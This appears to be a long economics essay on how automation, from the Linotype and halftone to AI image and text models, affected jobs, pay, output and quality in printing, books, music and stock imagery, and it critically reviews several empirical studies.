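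### How much demand has to grow

Many nineteenth-century economists believed that a machine usually created more jobs in its own trade than it destroyed, because lower prices raised sales. Barnett pointed out that sales would have to respond very strongly to the lower price for this to happen. The price of a product falls by a smaller percentage than its labour cost, since the manufacturer has to pay for the machine and the materials cost as much as before.

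A formula shows how strongly. Let *d* be the fraction of labour saved per unit, *s* the share of labour in the original price, and *e* the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If producers pass the whole saving on to buyers and we ignore the cost of the machine, then

employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *sd*)^(−*e*)

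The first bracket is the labour each unit still takes. The second is the new price as a fraction of the old one, and raising it to the power −*e* gives the growth in sales.

Suppose a machine saves three-quarters of the labour (*d* = 0.75) and labour was 40% of the price (*s* = 0.4). The price falls by 30%. With an elasticity of 1, sales rise by 43% and employment falls by 64%. To keep everyone employed, sales must quadruple, which requires an elasticity of about 3.9, and few products have demand that elastic.

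Shorter hours make this a little easier. If the working day also falls by a fifth, as it did for Linotype operators, sales need to grow only 3.2 times, and an elasticity of about 3.3 is enough if hourly pay stays the same. If workers keep their old daily pay instead, each hour costs a quarter more, the price falls by less, and the elasticity has to be about 3.6.

The table gives the elasticity needed to keep employment constant, with no change in hours.

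| Labour saved per unit | Labour is 20% of price | Labour is 40% of price | Labour is the whole price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 11.6 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Workers whose wages are a small part of the price are in the weakest position, because even a large saving on their labour hardly lowers what the buyer pays.

A compositor sets a page once, however many copies are printed, so the amount of work for compositors depended on the number of pages. Their wages were a small part of the price of a newspaper but a much larger part of the cost of setting a page, so the Linotype could reduce the cost of setting a page by a much larger proportion than the price of the paper. Barnett noted that if publishers had used the saving to sell more copies at a lower price, press workers would have gained but compositors would not. Instead, publishers competed by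 adding pages. Kjaer's figures give a rough estimate of the effect. Between 1896 and 1916, the composing room's labour per page fell by nearly half, while a typical paper doubled in length. Total hours therefore hardly changed, and because the working day became shorter, the same hours employed more people. The figures come from different newspapers, and the lower cost of typesetting was not the only cause, since cities and advertising were also growing.

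Demand can also become less elastic as prices fall. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more because people bought much more as prices fell. Once people had most of what they wanted, further gains in productivity reduced employment. Newspapers may have followed the same path. A reader with a 12-page paper might welcome 24 pages, but few people have time to read 200. The New York Daily News set more type after it automated, but not enough to keep as many printers employed.

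Competition from other products can have the same effect, as it did for stone. QualityInfo's *Technology Reduces Employment in the Printing Industry* cites a government projection that American printing jobs would fall by about 18% between 2014 and 2024, partly because of automation and partly because printers were losing business to other media. The fall in print work is therefore weak evidence that readers already had all the printed material they wanted.

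Even highly elastic demand cannot preserve a job once automation has removed all of its work. When a reporter's typing sets the type directly, *d* for the compositor is close to 1, so the formula gives almost zero employment, however many more pages people want.

### Simpler tasks and expert tasks

The formula treats a job as a quantity of labour, but most jobs combine easy and difficult tasks. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes, because the hardest task in a job limits who can do that job. If a machine takes over the simpler tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, fewer people qualify, and pay rises while employment falls. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

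The main example in Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* is two kinds of American clerk who lost routine work to computers. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with problem-solving and difficult reconciliations. Inventory clerks lost the complex tracking and pricing calculations and were left mainly with counting and stocking.

| | Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | Jobs, 1980 to 2018 |
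|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (down 32%) |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

The contrast is real, but average real pay rose by about a quarter over the same period, so accounting clerks' pay rose only about a tenth relative to the average worker's. Amazon and other online retailers also needed many more warehouse workers, which would have created jobs for inventory clerks even if their work had not become easier.

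To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to turn each task description into a set of numbers representing its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in the same occupation in 2018, and counted unmatched 2018 tasks as added.

The researchers measured expertise by the rarity of the words in each description. Specialists use words such as "conduit" that other people seldom need, so a task described in rare words from one subject probably takes special knowledge. The measure can overrate a task like mopping, because "mop" is fairly rare in print, and it underrates managers' work, because the descriptions are vague. The researchers corrected some errors with a list of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. Among occupations with similar levels of education,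 those that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 15% more in 1980 and 18% more in 2018.

When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to similar occupations. Separately, a 10% increase in an occupation's number of tasks was associated with about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. These are averages with many exceptions. Changes in expertise alone accounted for less than 4% of the variation in pay growth and just over 2% of the variation in job growth.

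Such a correlation could have other causes, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had simply lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The calculated change predicted later pay well, but it predicted employment only after they removed four occupations that had shrunk drastically: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. They acknowledge that these occupations contradict their model, which assumes that every job keeps some tasks no machine can do. This is a serious limitation for a history of printing, because compositors had much in common with those four occupations.

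Another, simpler explanation for the accounting clerks is that each clerk could do more, and employers may not have needed four or five times as much accounting. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming that demand is elastic, but they accept it as a plausible alternative. Data on vacancies could help distinguish the two explanations. If too few people were qualified, employers would have struggled to fill posts, whereas if employers needed fewer clerks, they would have advertised fewer posts.

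A task like proofreading can be skilled work for an editorial assistant but a side task for a professor. Proofreaders' expertise score rose as simple tasks, such as laying the proof beside the copy, disappeared from their job description.

### The five waves compared

The table brings together the evidence from the earlier sections. "Old skill" means the skill of the people who did the work before.

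| Tool | Task removed | Price | Demand | Old skill still useful? | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | Picking up, spacing and sorting type | Much lower | More pages | Almost all of it | Fell, then grew | Up at least 20% an hour, flat per day |
| Halftone | Turning tones into lines | Down at least 85% | More pictures, no full count | Retouching, for a time | Most engravers lost theirs | No good figures |
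| Phototypesetting and computers | Casting type, ending lines, assembling metal | No good figures | Grew too little | Very little | Trade nearly disappeared | Fell relative to press operators |
| Desktop publishing | Retyping and paste-up | Typesetting bills much lower | Many small publications | Yes for designers, partly for typesetters | Down in prepress, up in design | Designers' median flat, top tenth higher |
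| Stock images | None | From hundreds of dollars to about $1 | Many new buyers | All of it | Photographers grew with population | Much less per picture, no good average |

The Linotype fits Barnett's account well, since he based that account partly on it. Because the machine took over mostly manual work, Autor and Thompson would predict that hourly pay would rise and employment would fall relative to other trades. Hourly pay did rise, but so did employment, because demand for more pages was so strong.

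The halftone removed the wood engraver's most expert task, so by Autor and Thompson's reasoning, less skilled people should have entered the trade and pushed pay down. This may have happened if the trade includes everyone who made printing plates for pictures. But wood engravers had too little other work left to fill a job. Publishers spent the savings on pictures that other people made, so what happened to wood engravers depended on how useful their old skill still was.

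Phototypesetting lowered pay, as Autor and Thompson would expect when a job loses its expert tasks. They would also expect employment to rise, which it did only if we count all the typists and reporters whose keystrokes now set type. More people could do the work, but most of them already had another job title. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* quotes Thompson on taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Pay fell and the number of drivers rose. The statistics counted the newcomers because they were still taxi drivers, and this example would not have fit either if they had kept other job titles.

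Desktop publishing gave designers the typesetters' tasks, which should have raised both jobs and pay. It also made layout easier to learn, which should have brought in newcomers and held pay down. Together, the two effects might produce more jobs at a flat median wage. But because they push pay in opposite directions and nobody has measured either for designers, they would have been consistent with almost any change in pay.

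Stock images fit neither account, because they removed no task from the photographer's job. The formula can be extended to cover them by counting the labour behind each picture used instead of each picture made. That labour fell almost to zero, which would imply heavy job losses unless the use of pictures grew enormously. Photographers' employment held up because much of their work, such as weddings, could not be replaced by stock images.

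The "desktop publisher" is the other case that doesn't fit. Most of those jobs disappeared because editors and designers learned to do the work, not because a machine took it over. Barnett, like Autor and Thompson, mainly follows work as it passes from people to machines, and their methods would not have predicted this loss.

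## How cheap production can raise and lower average quality at once

When editors, secretaries and club officers took over typesetting, they changed who made documents and how many were made. A change like this can raise average quality by one measure and lower it by another. An invented example, loosely based on desktop publishing, shows how.

Suppose the people of a town make 1,000 documents a year, and a judge scores each one out of 100 for execution. Professionals typeset 100 of them, and amateurs type the rest on typewriters. Then a cheap layout program arrives. Professionals still typeset 80 of their 100 documents. Amateurs use the program for the other 920, and for 1,000 new documents that nobody would have made before.

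| Documents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typeset by professionals | 100, scoring 70 | 80, scoring 72 |
| Typewritten by amateurs | 900, scoring 30 | None |
| Made by amateurs with the program, replacing older documents | None | 920, scoring 45 |
| New documents, made by amateurs with the program | None | 1,000, scoring 40 |
| Average of all documents | 34 | 43.6 |
| Average of all typeset documents | 70 | 43.6 |

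The average document improves by almost ten points, but the average typeset document gets much worse, because only the professionals' 100 documents used to be typeset and now every document is. Vignelli compared amateurs' pages with professional typesetting, while Seybold compared laser printing with typewriters, so both could have been right.

The professionals' average could have risen from 70 to 72 without any improvement in their work. If the 20 jobs they lost had averaged 62, the 80 they kept already averaged 72. Only those 20 documents had to get worse.

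These averages describe the work made, counting each document once. To describe the work used, we can weight each document by its number of readers. Suppose the documents that professionals originally typeset have 500 readers each, the typewritten ones and their replacements have 20, and the new ones have five. The weighted average barely moves, from 59.41 to 59.45, even though the work made has changed a great deal.

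The overall average could also have fallen. If the new documents had scored 20 instead of 40, the average would have been 33.6, below the old 34, even though 900 of the original documents had improved by half.

### The best of a larger number

People who want one good picture care more about the best few than about the average. If quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 100 pictures will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 above it.

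If picture scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 pictures should score about 75. If a cheap tool produces 1,000 pictures that average only 45 with the same spread, the best should score about 77. The best picture would get worse only if the average fell below about 43. Adding more pictures helps less as the total grows, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the best score by only about 6 points.

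This result assumes that nobody can tell in advance which pictures will be good. If publishers could, they would already have chosen the best 100 of the 1,000 candidates, and lower costs would only add the 900 they had rejected. The newcomers' work must also vary enough. If the 900 newcomers had the same average but half the spread, their best picture would lie only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The result also depends on somebody finding the best picture among the 1,000.

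Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, give a harder example, in which the number of products rises from 200,000 to a million while average quality falls by half a standard deviation. They state that the 200th-best product would be better afterwards, but an exact calculation with their numbers gives a slightly different answer.

| Rank | Quality before (200,000 products) | Quality after (1 million products) |
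|---|---|---|
| 200th | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| 1,000th | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| 10,000th | 1.64 | 1.83 |

Quality here is measured in standard deviations above the old average. When both groups are ranked from best to worst, the larger group's products are better than the smaller group's at the same rank from about 740th place down, but slightly worse above it. The bell curve thins out quickly at the top, so moving it down by half a standard deviation removes 83% of the products that score above 3. Making five times as many products does not quite replace them. Cheap production can therefore improve the good and middling work on offer without improving the very best.

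### Recorded music after 1999

Digital recording and online sales made songs much cheaper to release. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, even though revenue from recorded music was collapsing. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) asked what listeners had gained from the extra songs.

The effect of cheaper production on quality depends on which songs would be missing if costs had stayed high. If record companies could predict sales perfectly, the missing songs would be the ones that sold worst, and few listeners would care. But if the companies often guessed wrong, some of the missing songs would be hits.

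Aguiar and Waldfogel used 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to estimate how much listeners valued each song. They then predicted each new song's appeal in the United States from information a record company would have had before releasing it, such as the artist's past sales. The predictions explained about a third of the variation in actual appeal. Finally, they removed the least promising two-thirds of the year's new songs, about 90,000, and calculated the loss of consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

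The loss was $10.1 million. Removing the two-thirds of songs that turned out to be least popular would have cost listeners only $0.5 million, so most of the benefit came from songs that looked unpromising but did well.

The ratio of twenty depends heavily on how badly record companies predict success. In the 2016 version of the study, Aguiar and Waldfogel found that it would fall to 7.6 if forecasts explained 43% of the variation instead of about 32%. The gain was also small beside that year's $7 billion in American recorded music sales, partly because listeners still had more than two million other tracks to choose from. The gain rises to about $43 million if it includes songs from earlier years that lower costs had made possible.

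Listeners seem to have found the good songs. Independent labels and new artists won a growing share of the bestsellers, often with music that the major companies had passed over. Online services such as Pandora helped because they could test a new song on a few people who already liked similar music, whereas a radio station tested it on thousands at once.

Sales measure popularity rather than merit, so Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, also built an index from critics' retrospective judgements. He has argued that the quality of new music rose after 1999 even though revenue fell.

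### Books since language models

People still wrote the songs when music became cheap to distribute. But language models, which are AI systems that produce text, can write much of a book, so they may change the quality of new work as well as its quantity.

Amazon listed about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month in 2020 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel took a random sample of 331,360 ebooks from 2020 to 2025 and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through an AI detector. The detector found almost no AI text in books released before 2023, but by 2025 it found some in more than 60% of new titles.

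Reimers and Waldfogel measured quality by the number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long a book had been on sale. This is really a measure of use, and they have since changed "Quality" to "Usage" in the paper's title. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and lower star ratings.

Most of this gap arose because new authors, and authors whose earlier books had attracted few readers, were the most likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed each year, probably because the models improved.

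The average new book became less popular, but the number of moderately popular books rose. In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most popular new books each month were no more popular than before, while books ranked below them were more popular than before. This roughly matches the bell-curve calculation for growing output and a falling average.

NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of an earlier version, reports that consumer surplus would have fallen by 13% if average quality had dropped and the number of books had not grown. With the extra books, it rose by about 5%.

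In their May 2026 revision, Reimers and Waldfogel compared the value readers get from all new books with the value they would get from only those without AI text. By this method, AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 gain is small for a tripling of output, but many of the extra books had hardly any readers. One author in the data had published 456 titles, which had 37 ratings in total. In the January version, they had used a different method and projected an eventual gain of between a quarter and a half, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction.

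The comparison assumes that the other books would have been much the same without AI. Some evidence supports this. Authors who were already publishing before 2023 released more books afterwards, while their output of books without AI text stayed stable.

Income can fall even when output is stable. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, checked the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These figures probably exaggerate the change because the sample excludes books published before 2023, so it starts almost empty and then accumulates older titles, which usually sell more slowly.

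Comparing books only on their pre-orders and first 90 days on sale avoids that problem. Among books with no AI text, revenue per selling title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where it rose by 35%. AI text appeared latest in that genre and was least common there. This suggests that AI books took sales from the others but doesn't prove it, because authors writing without AI were also competing with one another and readers' tastes may have changed.

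Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12% of the sales. A few did very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 before Amazon's share. Among top sellers, books with this much AI text shared more rare phrases with existing books than books without AI text did. Someone looking only at ratings and sales would miss this loss of originality.

The two studies do not contradict each other. Readers can gain from having more to choose from while authors earn less per book.

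### Search costs and the loss of professionals

Reimers and Waldfogel use a formula for consumer surplus in which an extra book can never do harm, however bad it is. But real readers have to spend time avoiding bad books. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) calls the wider choice of middling books a modest gain if people can easily ignore the poor ones.

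Suppose a club secretary needs a poster template, and 10 of the 100 available are suitable. If the secretary opens them in random order, she or he will need about nine tries on average to find one. A cheap tool then raises the total to 1,000, of which 20 are suitable. There are now twice as many suitable templates, but the secretary has to open about 48 on average to find one.

A filter can reverse this. If it removes 90% of the unsuitable templates and mistakenly removes 10% of the suitable ones, 18 suitable templates remain among 116. The secretary then needs about six tries to find one, fewer than before the tool arrived. Stock image sites use reviewers and search rankings as filters.

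Ershov (2024), in *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets*, used a redesign of part of Google's Android app store to show that adding apps directly reduced downloads per app. Better search may not fully relieve this crowding, because it can attract weaker work. Ershov (2016), in *The Effect of Consumer Search Costs on Entry and Quality*, found that when games became easier to find, the number of new games rose by 33% relative to other apps, but their quality fell.

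The best work is most at risk if professionals leave. If scores within each group of the town's documents have a standard deviation of 10, the best of the 80 professional documents should score about 96. Without the professionals, amateurs averaging 45 would have to make roughly four million documents to produce one as good, assuming that scores still follow a bell curve so far from the average. Making more documents can compensate for a small gap in average quality, but hardly for one this wide.

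Such a loss might take years to appear, because experienced people can keep working after beginners stop joining them, as the last Monotype compositors of mathematics did.

The book data show little sign of authors leaving so far. In a stock image market, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI pictures crowded out non-AI ones, although the quality and variety of the pictures sold rose. Professionals can also stay in a trade but put less effort into each piece. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with professional illustrators in which AI sped up the early stages of a picture but made further effort less worthwhile. Many of the illustrators stopped sooner and accepted a worse final picture.

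## Generative image models: measured effects on markets and pictures

Between July and October 2022, several companies opened image models to the public, and soon anyone could turn a written description into a picture in under a minute. AI pictures then spread quickly in some parts of the online art and stock image markets and hardly at all in others. Economists have used these differences to estimate how the models changed artists' output and sales. The evidence on income and on the pictures themselves is weaker.

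### From noise to a picture

Most image models make pictures by removing noise. During training, a program spoils a captioned picture with random noise, and a neural network estimates that noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. If *x* is the picture, *n* the noise and *a* a number between 0 and 1, then

spoiled picture = √*a* × *x* + √(1 − *a*) × *n*

Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error of its estimates over millions of pictures and many values of *a*. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of what the network estimates to be noise. The written description influences each estimate. Some newer models instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

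Since the starting noise is random, the same description gives a different picture each time. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows two pictures made from one description, and the guitar's fittings and the player's clothes differ between them. This matters little in a single illustration but spoils a comic, where a character has to look the same in every panel. Models released since 2025 keep characters much more consistent, because the user can supply a picture of the character for the model to follow.

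| Step | Illustrator or photographer | Image model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to show | Discusses it with the client | Client has to decide and describe it |
| Rough versions | Sketches or test shots | Dozens within minutes |
| Finished picture | Drawing, or a shoot with a location and models | Yes, unless it must record something real |
| Changes | Redrawing or retouching | By written request, though other details may change too |
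| Lettering | Drawn or typeset | Usually correct in headlines, less reliable in long text |
| Same character again | Drawn from earlier pictures | From a reference picture, with small differences to check |

Editing tools also work on ordinary photographs. Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery* describes tools that can change parts of a licensed picture, extend its edges to make room for text, or place a customer's product in an invented scene. A rowing club could therefore keep a real photograph of its crew and replace a grey sky.

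In 2022 the art site DeviantArt charged less than ten cents a request for its image generator, which made three pictures in a minute. The staged photograph of a rowing crew in the earlier example cost $600, enough to buy at least 6,000 requests.

### A stock site lets AI pictures in

In December 2022 one of the largest stock image sites announced that it would accept AI pictures, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists had to label AI pictures and could lose their accounts if they lied. The site did not accept AI pictures as "editorial" images, which show real brands or news. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this exception in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* to estimate how AI affected the rest of the market.

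The study treated each of 1,841 narrow search terms as a small market. Of these, 1,446, such as "tennis ball", were open to AI. The other 395 were brand names, such as Starbucks, which were closed to AI and served as the control group. The sample held almost 3.3 million pictures by about 62,000 artists. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the closed markets from the change in the open ones, so anything that affected the whole site equally should cancel out.

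The two groups followed similar trends before the announcement but were not very alike. About 82% of new pictures in the average branded market sold, against 24% in the others, so a fall in advertising, for instance, might have affected the two groups differently. Artists could also have moved from the open markets to the closed ones, which would exaggerate the damage in the open ones. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on the control markets whose pictures least resembled those in the open markets, and got largely similar results.

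*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) revised the estimates substantially. The middle column below shows the coefficients from the 2025 paper's tables, converted into percentages.

| Change in markets open to AI | 2025, as announced | 2025, from the coefficients | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| New pictures made without AI | About 800 fewer a month | −20% | −15% |
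| Artists making pictures without AI | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | "Substantially" lower | −32% | −28% |
| Predicted quality | About +2% | +0.9% | +10% |

Part of the difference comes from reading a change in logarithms as a percentage. The 2025 regressions measured changes in natural logarithms, and the coefficient for new pictures was 0.786. This was announced as 78%, but a rise of 0.786 in the logarithm multiplies the number by 2.19, an increase of 119%. The same error made the growth in sales look smaller. Even the converted figures are approximate, because Goldberg and Lam added one to every count before taking logarithms so that they could include months with a count of zero. If sales rise from 5 to 8, the true increase is 60%, but this method compares 6 with 9 and finds 50%. The distortion is greatest for small counts, and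 half of the open markets had five or fewer sales a month.

Arithmetic cannot explain why the reported growth in artists fell by nearly half in the new version, or why the reported quality gain grew tenfold. Goldberg describes the new version's quality measures as novel, so the two quality figures may not measure the same thing.

The main results are the same in both versions: total sales rose, and sales of pictures made without AI fell by about 30%. The versions differ on the artists who kept working without AI. In the 2026 figures, sales of their pictures fell by about the same proportion as the number of such artists, so sales per remaining artist hardly changed, although each made about a fifth more pictures. In the 2025 figures, sales per remaining artist fell by about 12%. These per-artist figures are rough calculations from separate estimates.

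The count of artists covers people who added a picture made without AI in a given month, so a photographer who switched entirely to AI would count as a loss. Some of the others who dropped out of the count may have taken their work to another site. Competition also cannot explain the whole fall, because the number of artists working without AI had already dropped by 16% in the first six months after the announcement, before the policy took effect.

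### More sales, but a smaller chance for each picture

Goldberg and Lam also built a theoretical model of the market in which each artist decides whether to make a picture and whether to use AI. Buyers decide whether the site is worth searching, look at pictures in random order, and buy one if it suits them well enough. The outcome depends on how much cheaper AI pictures are to make and how much better or worse buyers find them.

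If AI pictures are cheap and poor enough, they fill the search results, buyers leave and total sales fall. If they are only slightly worse than human-made pictures, the wider choice can attract enough buyers to raise sales. If they are better as well as cheaper, sales rise, but so many artists join the market that each picture is less likely to sell. Each picture's chance of selling improves only if the advantage in quality is very large compared with the saving in cost.

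The site seemed to fit the third case. Total sales and predicted quality rose, while the share of new pictures that sold fell about five percentage points from roughly a third. But the only evidence that AI pictures were better, and not just more varied, is the quality measure.

That measure came from a program trained on pictures from before the rule change to predict which would sell. Given one picture that had sold and one that had not, it would rank the sold one higher 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score therefore means that a picture resembles those that used to sell. This is some evidence of fitness for use but little evidence of originality, since the program can't detect the appeal of something buyers had never seen. It might also miss a badly drawn hand in a picture with a popular subject. The score doesn't reflect supply either, so the thousandth picture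 of a smiling team in an office may score as well as the first but be worth much less to a buyer.

The effects differed by subject. In markets where most pictures showed people, the number of new pictures rose by about 145%, compared with 87% in other markets. Yet production without AI fell by 17% in these markets, less than the 23% fall elsewhere. Pictures of people need a signed release from anyone recognisable, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this gave photographers with real models a legal advantage. In small, specialised markets, AI pictures sometimes took over almost completely.

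Goldberg said in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar 2025) that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones, as one would hope from competition. The estimates support this only to the extent that the quality measure is reliable. The non-AI pictures that sold showed no clear improvement in quality, and Goldberg and Lam thought the large number of AI pictures was making good ones harder to find.

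By May 2025, AI pictures made up almost half of Adobe Stock's library, with about 313 million against 342 million other pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). The AI pictures had been added in three years, compared with two decades for the rest. An early count in Notebookcheck's *AI-generated images found to make more money on Adobe Stock* found that 9% of AI pictures had sold at least once, compared with 13% of all pictures, so their share of sales was probably smaller than their share of the library.

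The study's data end in early 2024 and do not capture buyers who stopped using stock sites and made their own pictures. Shutterstock's paid downloads fell by almost a fifth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the sales growth Goldberg and Lam measured may not have lasted.

### Illustrators who posted less

Artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, mostly make their work free to view and earn money through subscriptions, commissions and printed books. On 3 October 2022 an American company launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated. The share was only 4% for new comics, because the generator could not keep a character consistent from one panel to the next.

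Kim and colleagues followed more than 700,000 people who had posted before the launch, using comic artists as the control group. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. Fewer than one in 200 of these people used AI for most of their later posts, although the data would miss an artist who used it only for a first sketch. New illustrators made about 90% of the AI pictures. The new illustrators who relied on AI posted an average of 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

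Uploads by commercial illustrators, who mostly linked to places where they sold work, fell 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists. Uploads by other illustrators fell 9.4% relative to those of other comic artists. But commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch, relative to other comic artists, so the same coefficients imply that commercial illustrators cut their uploads by less than non-commercial ones did. The larger relative fall for commercial illustrators may reflect missed growth more than a cut in uploads.

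Two further results suggest that competition caused at least part of the decline. Bookmarks for illustrations fell relative to those for comics, and uploads fell most among artists who drew characters from series popular with AI users, such as Pokémon. A general dislike of AI would not obviously affect artists who draw one series more than those who draw another.

On DeviantArt, the cause was probably different. The site launched its own generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022 and included members' pictures in the training data by default. It reversed the default within days, but many artists stopped posting in protest. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared digital artists with makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whom the generator hardly threatened, and found that digital artists who did not use AI posted 21% fewer works.

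Lin then looked at 1,467 artists who also used Instagram and found that they posted no fewer works there. They seem to have kept making pictures but withheld some from DeviantArt. This did not lower the quality of the works they still posted on DeviantArt, judging by the likes and comments the same works received on Instagram. A fall in uploads to one site is therefore poor evidence that artists are producing less, and the Pixiv study has no similar check.

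The two estimates also cover different groups of artists. Lin studied only artists who had appeared in DeviantArt's daily selection of featured work, whereas Kim and colleagues included everyone on Pixiv. The decline on Pixiv was much larger among the most productive 1% of artists, so a study limited to prominent artists will probably overstate the average effect.

The Pixiv data end in March 2023, when comics were still somewhat harder for image models to produce. Models can now follow a reference picture, so comic artists may have lost much of that protection.

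### Freelance jobs

Early studies of how generative AI affected freelance image work had conflicting results. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), one analysis of the freelance site Upwork found fewer writing and coding jobs but no effect on image work, while another found that designers and artists had lost jobs and pay. A third study, cited in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found a 17% drop in postings for image creation. All three examined the first year or so of the new models, when the tools were changing from month to month.

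The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), which compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which have an interest in the findings.

| Type of work | Share of Upwork postings, early 2026 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
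| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

Art and illustration made up 5.9% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, more than five times its share of Upwork postings. Video and animation made up 1.0% of the conversations and 10.0% of the postings. People may now make simple pictures themselves but still hire someone for a finished film. For 43 of 63 kinds of work, share on Upwork fell if the work was common in ChatGPT and rose if it was less common. The other 20 did not follow this pattern, so direct replacement is at best part of the explanation.

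Shares of postings do not show whether the number of illustration jobs fell. If Upwork's total postings had grown by 13%, there would have been as many illustration postings as the year before. Not every posting leads to a contract, and the figures for these categories do not include pay.

Clients may also be choosing freelancers differently. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied Upwork contracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the categories most exposed to AI, workers' descriptions of their skills and experience came to predict whom clients wanted less well, while their hourly rates came to predict it better. The finding covers all kinds of exposed work, so the effect may be stronger or weaker for illustration.

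Interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) help explain why freelancers use tools they fear. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used AI and seven said it was replacing human work. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now took at most 15 minutes. Clients who know this are unlikely to keep paying for several days' work, so the designer would need many more clients to earn the same. A sample of 11 is too small to show how common this is.

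Using broader American data, the economist Christos Makridis compared artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. He found no clear fall in earnings in the more exposed occupations relative to the others, while the results for employment varied with the method. He summarised the results in the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*. The study is only a weak test of image models because its measure of exposure counts tasks that language models can help with, so it could rank a writer as highly exposed and an illustrator as fairly safe.

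### What artists say about their income

Surveys usually ask people whether they have lost work because of AI. Respondents can count the commissions they received, but they often have to guess why they did not get others.

In January 2026 the Association of Photographers surveyed its members and claimed that 58% had lost work to AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The association is a British trade body that campaigns for AI companies to pay when they use its members' pictures. About 600 of roughly 3,000 members responded, and those who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the figure may be too high. The same respondents reported that their incomes had risen by 10% in a year, perhaps because they replaced the lost jobs or raised their fees.

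The association's figures for financial losses are even weaker. It reported a total loss of about £1 million, or £34,900 per person. That implies only 29 people, far fewer than the almost 350 who would make up 58% of 600. Either very few respondents said how much they had lost, or the average was not calculated from that total.

*The Silent Collapse*, published by the picture agency trade body CEPIC, puts the possible annual loss at $232 million to $698 million, assuming that AI replaces between 5% and 15% of the demand for stock images. These figures are not evidence that the loss has happened.

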